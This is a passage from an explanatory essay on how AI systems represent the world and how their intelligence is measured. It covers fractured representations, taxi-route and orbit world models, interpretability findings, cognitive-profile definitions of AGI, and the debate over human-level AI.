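The input is only a position, so one can draw any neuron's activity across the picture and see what it contributes. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and distinct neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' activity forms an irregular patchwork, and the two sides don't match until the final layer.

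The researchers then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight only distorts the picture. Their explanation is that the evolved network stores the pattern for one side of the face and uses it for both, so changing that pattern usually changes both sides. The trained network works out the two sides separately.

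The trained network has what is called a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network represents one idea, such as the shape of half a face, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. For example, neurons that change a woman's hair colour in a picture also change the leaves behind her.

No output score could distinguish these networks, because the skull image contains each network's answer to every question in its domain. Most tests sample only a few of the possible questions, but even a complete test would give both networks the same score. Output scores also couldn't distinguish Block's lookup table from an intelligent speaker who gives the same replies. To find a difference between the networks, an examiner would have to ask for points outside the frame or alter the networks. *Towards Error-Centric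 Intelligence II* (2025) describes such representations as equivalent under observation but not under intervention.

The researchers judged by eye which changes were meaningful, but they published all the changes and found the same contrast in two other pictures. A bigger limitation is that the trained network was trained on one finished picture of a skull, and nothing in its training rewarded a separate control for the mouth. The evolved network developed its structure over a long series of pictures that people had picked. The experiment shows that ordinary training can miss an orderly solution, but not how often this happens with richer data.

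### From the skull to large models

In what they call a position paper, Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models are fractured too. Their evidence is mostly a few odd failures. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong all three times for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's. If a model had one procedure for adding, or for attaching a thumb, the kind of object shouldn't matter.

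GPT-4 correctly answers an addition problem about chickens. Kumar and colleagues say that it may have unified its methods of addition, or may still have separate ones and only have seen enough examples to hide this. Their hypothesis is therefore hard to test from behaviour, because errors support it but correct answers aren't evidence against it. They also leave open whether a network trained on trillions of skull images would discover symmetry on its own. To settle the question for a large model, researchers would have to look inside it to see whether it uses one procedure or several.

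### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Researchers have also studied whether a network that predicts sequences acquires a world model, an internal representation of how the things behind the sequences work. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used records of taxi rides to generate routes across a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained three models without the map, one on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with some random variation, and a third on routes that wandered at random.

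All three models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and the first model found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places. But predicting a legal move can be very easy. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, even though it stores nothing about the board.

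They therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes bring a taxi to the same corner with the same destination, a model with a coherent map should accept the same onward directions after both. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test, and the random-route model 0.50. In a second test, the models had to recognise onward directions that were possible from one situation but not from another. The shortest-route model found 20 per cent of them and the random-route model nearly all.

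Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-route model's directions. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. When the researchers added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the model's errors, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to the real one, so a few random errors could not explain the result.

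The practical test was a detour. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's choice with a random legal one. A driver with a good map would simply plan a new route. The percentages of valid routes were:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on varied shortest routes | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
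| Trained on random routes | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The random-route model handled detours well, even though its map had seemed so bad. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the model. They averaged its internal activity over many rides through each intersection to get a characteristic pattern for each one. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, these patterns identified the taxi's position on new rides at least 90 per cent of the time.

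To check that the model used these patterns, the researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's current intersection mid-ride with the pattern for another intersection near its destination. The model then chose the correct turn for the new intersection in 93 per cent of 200 trials. It never did so without the swap, and did so in only 8 per cent of trials with patterns for random intersections. The model also represented most of the connections between intersections. When the researchers supplied an intersection and a direction, the pattern that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection for 77 per cent of streets.

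Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns to a failure in how the model tracks its position on the map. The model stores thousands of overlapping patterns in a small part of its internal activity. On long rides that are still far from their destination, the signal for the current position weakens and the pattern for a wrong intersection can override it. Such rides were very rare in training. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. In their version of the detour test, which forced the turns to which the model gave the lowest probability, success rose only from 63 to 72 per cent. Most of the detour failures remained, so either the repair was incomplete or something else is also wrong.

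The earlier conclusion holds up better for the other two models. The same method reliably identified only 12.7 per cent of intersections in the model trained on shortest routes and 17.1 per cent in the one trained on varied routes. Both models still had an internal signal for the direction of the destination, which may help them on ordinary routes.

Judging the maps from outputs alone was therefore misleading. The shortest-route model produced excellent routes despite having a poor map, while the random-route model had a good map even though the reconstruction from its outputs was tangled. Beckmann and colleagues also trained a smaller model on random routes. Its map was about as good as the large model's, but it handled detours better because it lost track of its position less often.

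### Planets without gravity

Directions through a city need only a list of places and connections. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model could get from predictions to a physical law. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to many other problems:

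F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions. The researchers then gave it a little extra training to predict forces. A model that had already learned Newton's law should need only a few examples to work out the rest. After training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, this model predicted the others poorly.

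In a larger version of this test, the researchers used a program that searches for the simplest formula that fits a set of numbers. The program found a different formula for the model's predicted forces in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The program recovered the correct law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities. The five formulas may exaggerate how systematic the model's mistakes are, since the program returns some formula even for a set of errors. But they are good evidence that the model didn't apply Newton's law.

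Such a model should do badly on new tasks that depend on the same underlying facts. The researchers tested this with models trained on the board game Othello. Models whose generalisations followed the state of the board more closely were also better at learning new tasks, such as identifying which colour had more pieces. The models' reconstructions of the board often contained mistakes but still gave the right set of legal moves. They had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move, which was all their original training required.

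*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit model's failure to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. The tokens start out unrelated, so the model has to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds in its internal representation. With distances represented this poorly, the model had little chance of finding a law that depends on them.

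Liu and colleagues then trained models on plain numerical coordinates for a simplified version of the problem. They added small errors to the past positions during training so the models would learn to recover from their own mistakes, and varied how many past positions each model could see. A model that saw 100 positions, which they called Keplerian, represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. A model that saw only two, which they called Newtonian, did the opposite.

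The Keplerian model predicted orbits more accurately, because an error in one position has less effect on an ellipse fitted through a hundred positions. The failure to learn the force law therefore did not reflect a general limit of this kind of network. Nothing in the original task rewarded using forces rather than ellipses.

### Adding 36 and 59

Models of taxi rides and planets are much smaller than commercial language models and see only one kind of data, but there is some evidence of incoherence in language models too. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 seating puzzles, and it solved every one in which the clues fixed everyone's place. But when two incomplete sets of clues left exactly the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible.

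Researchers have also found orderly structure inside language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more readable approximation of the model, traced how its internal features influenced one another as it produced an answer, and checked the results by altering features in the original model. *Language model mysteries revealed* notes that these methods capture only part of the computation.

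When Haiku adds 36 and 59, two pathways work in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, roughly by combining a number near 40 with a number near 50 to get something around 92. The other works out the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get the correct answer, 95, which is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

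When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own method of adding. This is a good reason to be cautious about the rules that models give for ARC puzzles. Steps written before an answer can still help produce it, unlike an explanation requested afterwards, so written reasoning isn't always a fiction.

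This sum is a poor fit for Kumar and colleagues' own definition of fractured representation, although they cite it as a sign of one. A fractured network does the same job twice in unconnected ways, whereas Haiku's two pathways do different jobs and the answer depends on both. Lindsey and colleagues also found that Haiku used some of the same machinery for addition in very different contexts, such as working out the year a journal volume appeared. The evolved skull network shows this kind of reuse, but GPT-3 seemed to lack it when it added up chickens. Lindsey and colleagues' evidence comes from one model and simple sums, so other skills in the same model may be much less orderly.

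### A shared workspace

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported structure that many tasks share. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026), draws on a theory of human consciousness. Most of what a brain does is automatic, such as controlling posture or turning lines on a page into words. According to the theory, a small part of the brain's activity enters a "global workspace", where many processes can use it. People can describe what is in the workspace, hold it in mind and reason with it.

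To look for a similar workspace in a language model, the researchers developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that the lens measures how strongly a pattern of internal activity affects the words the model eventually produces, averaged over many contexts. This identifies the concepts that the model is ready to put into words, even if it doesn't mention them. The resulting set of representations, the J-space, lies in a band of the model's middle layers. Bownds reports that it has all five properties the researchers associate with a workspace.

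One of those similarities, that the model can report these representations, follows partly from the method, because the J-lens selects representations by their effect on the model's words. The more important finding is that the model also uses the same representations for deliberate reasoning and can use them flexibly, while most of its processing happens outside them. A model could have had a separate set of representations for each task and still produced fluent text.

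The finding concerns what information is available to the rest of the system, not whether having that information feels like anything. A theorist who believes that experience is the sharing of information in a workspace has some reason to treat the result as evidence about experience. But that theory is disputed as an account of human experience, and a theorist who agrees with Searle would say that a program could reproduce the whole arrangement and feel nothing. The experiments can't settle the disagreement, because both theorists would expect the same measurements. The model's own statements don't help much either, since it learned to talk about experience from people who have it.

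Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) makes the comparison with brain activity that scientists call "consciously accessible", and *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, remarks on headlines that said Anthropic had found consciousness. Anthropic also published comments from outside experts, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) by Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory for the human brain. They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers, and the report changed partly in response, so they acted more like reviewers than like scientists independently repeating the experiments.

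### When an untidy representation is a worse one

Critics who conclude that a machine doesn't really think because its representation is fractured must also assume that human thinking is unified. Kumar and colleagues don't establish this, since their ideal comes from pictures bred on a website rather than recordings of brains. They believe that people avoid fractures by ignoring what they aren't ready to learn and by reorganising what they know, but they acknowledge that the reality is probably messier and that people may hold several representations of one idea at once.

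Some human behaviour looks much like GPT-3's trouble with chickens. In 1985 the psychologists Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann reported that Brazilian children who worked as street vendors could do sums at their stalls that they got wrong as written exercises, but nobody concluded that the children couldn't think. A person who adds 36 and 59 may also notice that the answer must be a little under 100 and end in 5. Many people might fail a test of thinking that ruled out machines for using untidy methods.

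The tools for examining a network's internal representations can also mislead. A probe is usually a simple formula that researchers fit to a network's activity to read off some fact, such as the taxi's position. It may detect information that the network never uses, much as a formula fitted to a monkey's neurons can predict their activity without explaining it. Beckmann and colleagues could read an intersection's latitude from their trained model almost perfectly, but the same method also recovered about half of the variation in latitude from an untrained network, which had learned nothing about Manhattan.

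A probe can also miss a representation because researchers looked for it in the wrong form. Vafa and colleagues point out that probes of an Othello model gave different results depending on whether researchers labelled the pieces as black and white or by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was. Swapping a representation and seeing the behaviour change, as in the taxi experiment, provides much stronger evidence, but only about representations that somebody thought to look for.

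Some imprecision in a model's internal representations is useful. In the random-route taxi model, intersections that allow the same turns have similar internal patterns. Beckmann and colleagues found that this similarity limits the effect of errors when the model tracks the wrong position, because a turn that is legal at the mistaken intersection is usually legal at the real one. The model can then recover its position over the next few moves. Such grouping looks like a failure to tell places apart, and Vafa and colleagues treated similar grouping in other models as a sign that those models had missed the true state of the world.

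Whether a representation is worse therefore depends on what the system has to do next. Liu and colleagues' Keplerian model is the better choice for forecasting a planet's position. They expect the Newtonian model to do better in situations unlike those it was trained on, though they didn't test this. A spacecraft that fires its engine halfway round its orbit would be a good test, because it leaves the ellipse that the Keplerian model has fitted but is still subject to the same law of gravity.

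## Cognitive profiles in place of a single score

Outsiders can rarely look inside the leading commercial models, so most comparisons with people still depend on test answers. Researchers can learn more from those answers by building a cognitive profile, a set of separate scores for different mental abilities, each compared with human scores. Two groups have proposed using such profiles to measure progress towards AGI.

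### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence, which has shaped nearly all the major IQ tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and looking at which ones the same people did well on. For example, people with large vocabularies usually know a lot of facts too, but they aren't necessarily much better at rotating shapes in their heads. The theory therefore treats knowledge and visual processing as separate broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. It places general intelligence above the broad abilities because people who do well in one tend to do somewhat better in the rest.

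Each ability is worth ten points, so the total is a percentage:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
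| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for long-term memory storage mean that neither model could learn anything lasting from its users. The tests include recalling an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day and summarising the end of a novel draft from the day before. GPT-5 can use what is in its current conversation, but that counts as working memory. People often get round the problem by giving a model a very long record to read, such as all the code for a program. This takes a lot of computing power, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. They call such workarounds "capability contortions", and another example is letting a model search the web because its own recall is unreliable. Neither model got any points for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements).

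Speed makes up a tenth of the total. Both models got full marks on the speed tests for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, and no marks on seven others, such as reaction time and control of a mouse pointer. Reading speed is worth one point however fast the model reads, so a model can't make up for a poor memory by reading a thousand times faster than a person.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. If memory storage counted for 20 points and the other abilities shared the remaining 80 equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to 51. They also describe the tasks without supplying a fixed exam, so that graders can use the best tests available. Two careful graders could therefore reach different totals, so a difference of a few points means little.

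### What an average leaves out

A system that scores 100 per cent on nine abilities and zero on the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90 per cent. Its geometric mean is zero, because the geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 per cent but no memory storage would have a kind of "amnesia", and recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

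An average score is more informative about a person than about an AI system because people who are good at one task tend to be good at others. AI abilities are "jagged": a system can be excellent at one task and surprisingly bad at a similar one. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect how many he has, but all the models they tested in 2025 did substantially worse on problems with such additions.

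Scores for single abilities are averages too. GPT-5 got seven points for on-the-spot reasoning, with full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people's beliefs, half marks for induction and none for adaptation. In the adaptation test, the solver has to work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback on each attempt.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a total that penalises imbalance. His formula covers a whole family of averages:

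M(p) = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

where s stands for each ability's score. When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and when p is −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. Fourati then averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1:

| | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
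| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

(He uses 58 for GPT-5's arithmetic mean, one point more than the published total.)

GPT-5's zero for memory storage should make its geometric mean zero. The mean comes out at 16 only because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formula working. If he had used 1 per cent, the result would have been about 39. The geometric mean is extremely sensitive to scores near zero. In the example with nine perfect scores, raising the tenth from 0 to 1 per cent lifts the geometric mean from 0 to 63, although the system has hardly improved.

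Fourati points out that his combined score of 24 is much closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10 and 18 per cent, than 58 is. This is weak support for his score, because a test's designers can make its percentages as low as they like by choosing harder questions.

His better argument is that abilities depend on each other, so one severe weakness can hold back the whole system. The case of Henry Molaison shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, and he needed care for the rest of his life, but he still scored above average on an intelligence test. A profile describes him better than either kind of average, because a geometric mean would put his intelligence near zero, which seems wrong, and an arithmetic mean would make his loss look minor.

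### Ranking systems among people

Hendrycks and colleagues compare models with an ideal of a well-educated adult, not with a sample of people who took the same tests. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, propose to collect that sample. They name eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition, which combine the others, bring the total to ten. The procedure has three steps:

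1. The system attempts a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks stay private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent organisation checks both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, researchers calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they recommend measuring it alongside each one.

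Burnell and colleagues also test the whole system, including any built-in tools, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think web search hides a weak memory. Burnell and colleagues admit that including tools causes difficulties. If a system can look up historical events, for example, a history quiz no longer tests what it remembers. Giving people the same search engine makes the comparison fairer, but the quiz still doesn't test memory.

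According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty shows significant weaknesses. Most people would also fall below the median on at least one. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share is larger, but probably still small. A system that beat the median on every faculty would therefore be a better all-rounder than most people in the sample.

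The result also depends on who is in the sample. A model could easily outperform 95 per cent of school leavers at contract law and still lose to most lawyers. Burnell and colleagues suggest a demographically representative group of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, points out that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people chosen at random. DeepMind's older Levels of AGI framework used skilled people for this reason. Its "competent AGI" level requires a system to match the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and according to the 2025 update, no system had reached it.

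Nobody appears to have published a profile of a newer model by either method. The website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and the three profiles in DeepMind's paper are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that there are still no good tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. GPT-5's score of 57 per cent is therefore weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

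### When people disagree with the answer key

A human sample is of little use if a benchmark's official answers are not the ones people would give. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 questions from each of ten AI benchmarks. The questions covered topics such as irony, moral judgement and what a character in a story believes, and each had one official answer. 240 people recruited online rated every possible answer on a slider from 1 to 100.

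On average, only 63.5 per cent of participants agreed with the official answer, and on more than a quarter of the questions fewer than half did. For example, most people thought the statement "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was supportive, but the benchmark's label was "unsupportive". In a revised version of the paper, with nine benchmarks and 117 participants, average agreement was 69.7 per cent.

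With labels like these, a model can become less like people as its score rises. A model that matched every label would score 100 per cent but give a different answer from about a third of the participants on a typical question. It would score well above the average person, and a company could report this as superhuman social understanding. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's. They also want benchmarks to record degrees of belief, since more than half of the ratings in their first experiment fell between 20 and 80.

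These findings apply mainly to questions that call for judgement. A sum has a correct answer even if most people get it wrong. People may also disagree because a question is badly worded and they interpret it differently, and a model that reproduced that disagreement would only be reproducing confusion. Ying and colleagues distinguish this from differences in judgement, but a count of how many people agreed can't separate the two.

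### Rating what each question requires

A profile is more useful to someone who also knows which abilities a task needs. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each test question on 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it takes. Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to a top category of 5 or above. A language model applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers checked its ratings against people's.

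Zhou and colleagues then test a system on these questions and observe how its success changes as the demand on each scale rises. This gives the system an ability level on every scale, which they can compare with the demands of a new question. Suppose a system's levels on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They would predict failure, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the system reaches only 2. Comparing averages would suggest success, since the system's average level is 2.25 and the question's average demand is 1.25. METR's time horizon also compares a system's ability with the difficulty of a task, but its only scale is human working time.

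The scale for the amount of work accounts for a common way of making tests harder, which is to add more work to each question. If a question contains ten easy sums and counts as correct only when all ten are right, a system that gets 95 per cent of such sums right will pass about 60 per cent of the time. Its score is lower because occasional errors add up, not because it is bad at arithmetic.

Zhou and colleagues used this method to profile 15 language models. Larger models did better mainly on knowledge, while reasoning models did better on logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds. Many benchmarks required abilities that their designers had not meant to test. The ratings also predicted success on individual questions better than other automatic methods did, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. This is the method's best feature, because it gives users a testable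 prediction of whether a model will get the next question right, which they can't get from an overall score of 80 per cent.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which builds on these scales, describes the ratings as the requirements that "a fully competent solver" must satisfy. A system that uses a shortcut might answer correctly without satisfying them. If the shortcut fails on new questions, the predictions will fail too, and researchers can detect the problem. If the shortcut keeps working, the system will get credit for an ability it may not have.

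### Ten results in place of one

Profiles are still open to the objection that scores don't show how a system reaches its answers. Burnell and colleagues state that their taxonomy focuses on what a system can accomplish, "not on how it does so", and cite Marr for the distinction. In Marr's terms, they replace one measurement at the computational level with ten. Two systems could have identical profiles and still work as differently as the two networks that drew the same skull. The taxonomy does list generating internal thoughts as an ability, but Burnell and colleagues concede that this may be impossible to evaluate.

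Cognitive profiles ignore mechanism for a good reason: this allows them to be used for any system, whatever its design. The private and varied tasks behind them should also expose many shortcuts. The Yale Review describes a network that judged photographs of skin lesions very accurately, partly because photographs of malignant lesions often included a ruler. Testing the network on new photographs without rulers would reveal the problem without anyone having to look inside it.

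Hendrycks and colleagues claim to go further by testing for the underlying abilities that people have. But they still infer those abilities from answers, and they take their categories from CHC theory, which describes how people differ from one another. Nobody has shown that a language model's abilities divide up in the same way. If models that were good at deduction tended to be good at music and bad at induction, the test would still produce a score for "on-the-spot reasoning", but that would be a poor name for any ability the models had. Ying and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether human categories fit AI systems before relying on them. Zhou and colleagues avoid processing speed and working memory because they think these categories reveal little about machines.

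A profile can still suggest where to look for a structural difference. GPT-5's zero for memory storage, for example, suggests that the model doesn't keep learning from its conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a structural remedy, a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience. GPT-5's total of 57 per cent would not have revealed either the fault or the remedy.

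### The dispute over human-level intelligence

In the February 2026 *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues claim that current systems have already reached human-level intelligence. They argue that we judge other people to have general intelligence by what they can do, without examining their brains or requiring them to be good at everything. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that anyone who makes fair comparisons and avoids "anthropocentric biases" should judge AI systems in the same way.

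The commentary sorts the evidence into three tiers, as Johnson explains in an article for the University of California. The lowest requires basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The next requires expert work, such as a gold medal at an academic olympiad and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The commentary argues that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that demanding the third would disqualify almost all humans. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, which reposts part of the commentary, lists evidence including olympiad gold medals, theorems proved with leading mathematicians and a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time. The commentary also accuses sceptics of always predicting failure just beyond whatever AI has most recently achieved.

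The Turing test is the weakest item on this list. If a machine were indistinguishable from a person, judges choosing between the two would pick the machine as the human about half the time. A rate of 73 per cent suggests that the judges had a mistaken idea of how people write. The expert work is much better evidence, because it covers many fields and some of it was new even to the experts.

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an earlier essay in Noema, offers a supporting analogy. ENIAC, a computer from 1945, was far slower and less reliable than today's machines, but it was already general-purpose. A system might likewise have general intelligence and still make many mistakes.

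Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the original idea of AGI required reliable performance in unfamiliar situations, which benchmarks don't show. Developers can train on a benchmark's questions or on close imitations of them. Like Block, they object to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they hadn't seen before, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

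The best evidence for cognitive profiles comes from a comparison of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave confident answers. Counting matching verdicts would not have shown this difference, which matters to anyone who relies on a model to indicate when its answer is uncertain.

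However, this experiment also counts against their claim that similar behaviour gives no insight into the underlying process, because the researchers found the difference by studying behaviour more closely, including the models' confidence and the criteria they used. The models judged news sources differently from people, but this is not enough to show that they lack general intelligence. Some of the reply's other evidence is becoming outdated. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models struggle with long tasks, but METR's latest results reportedly show the best models handling software tasks that take a person about a working week. The reply also cites AI's small effects on the economy, but these depend on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do.

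Part of the disagreement is about what the terms mean. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the commentary, objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. Chen and colleagues have a strong case if general intelligence means broad ability of the kind we recognise in people, but the evidence they list doesn't establish AGI if that also requires a system to set its own goals, keep learning and cope reliably with new situations. Both sides could accept GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage and still disagree about whether that score rules out general intelligence.

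Someone could test a current model's reliability in new situations by running DeepMind's procedure on it. If the model beat most people on the private tasks too, Quattrociocchi and colleagues could no longer explain its scores by training on the tests.
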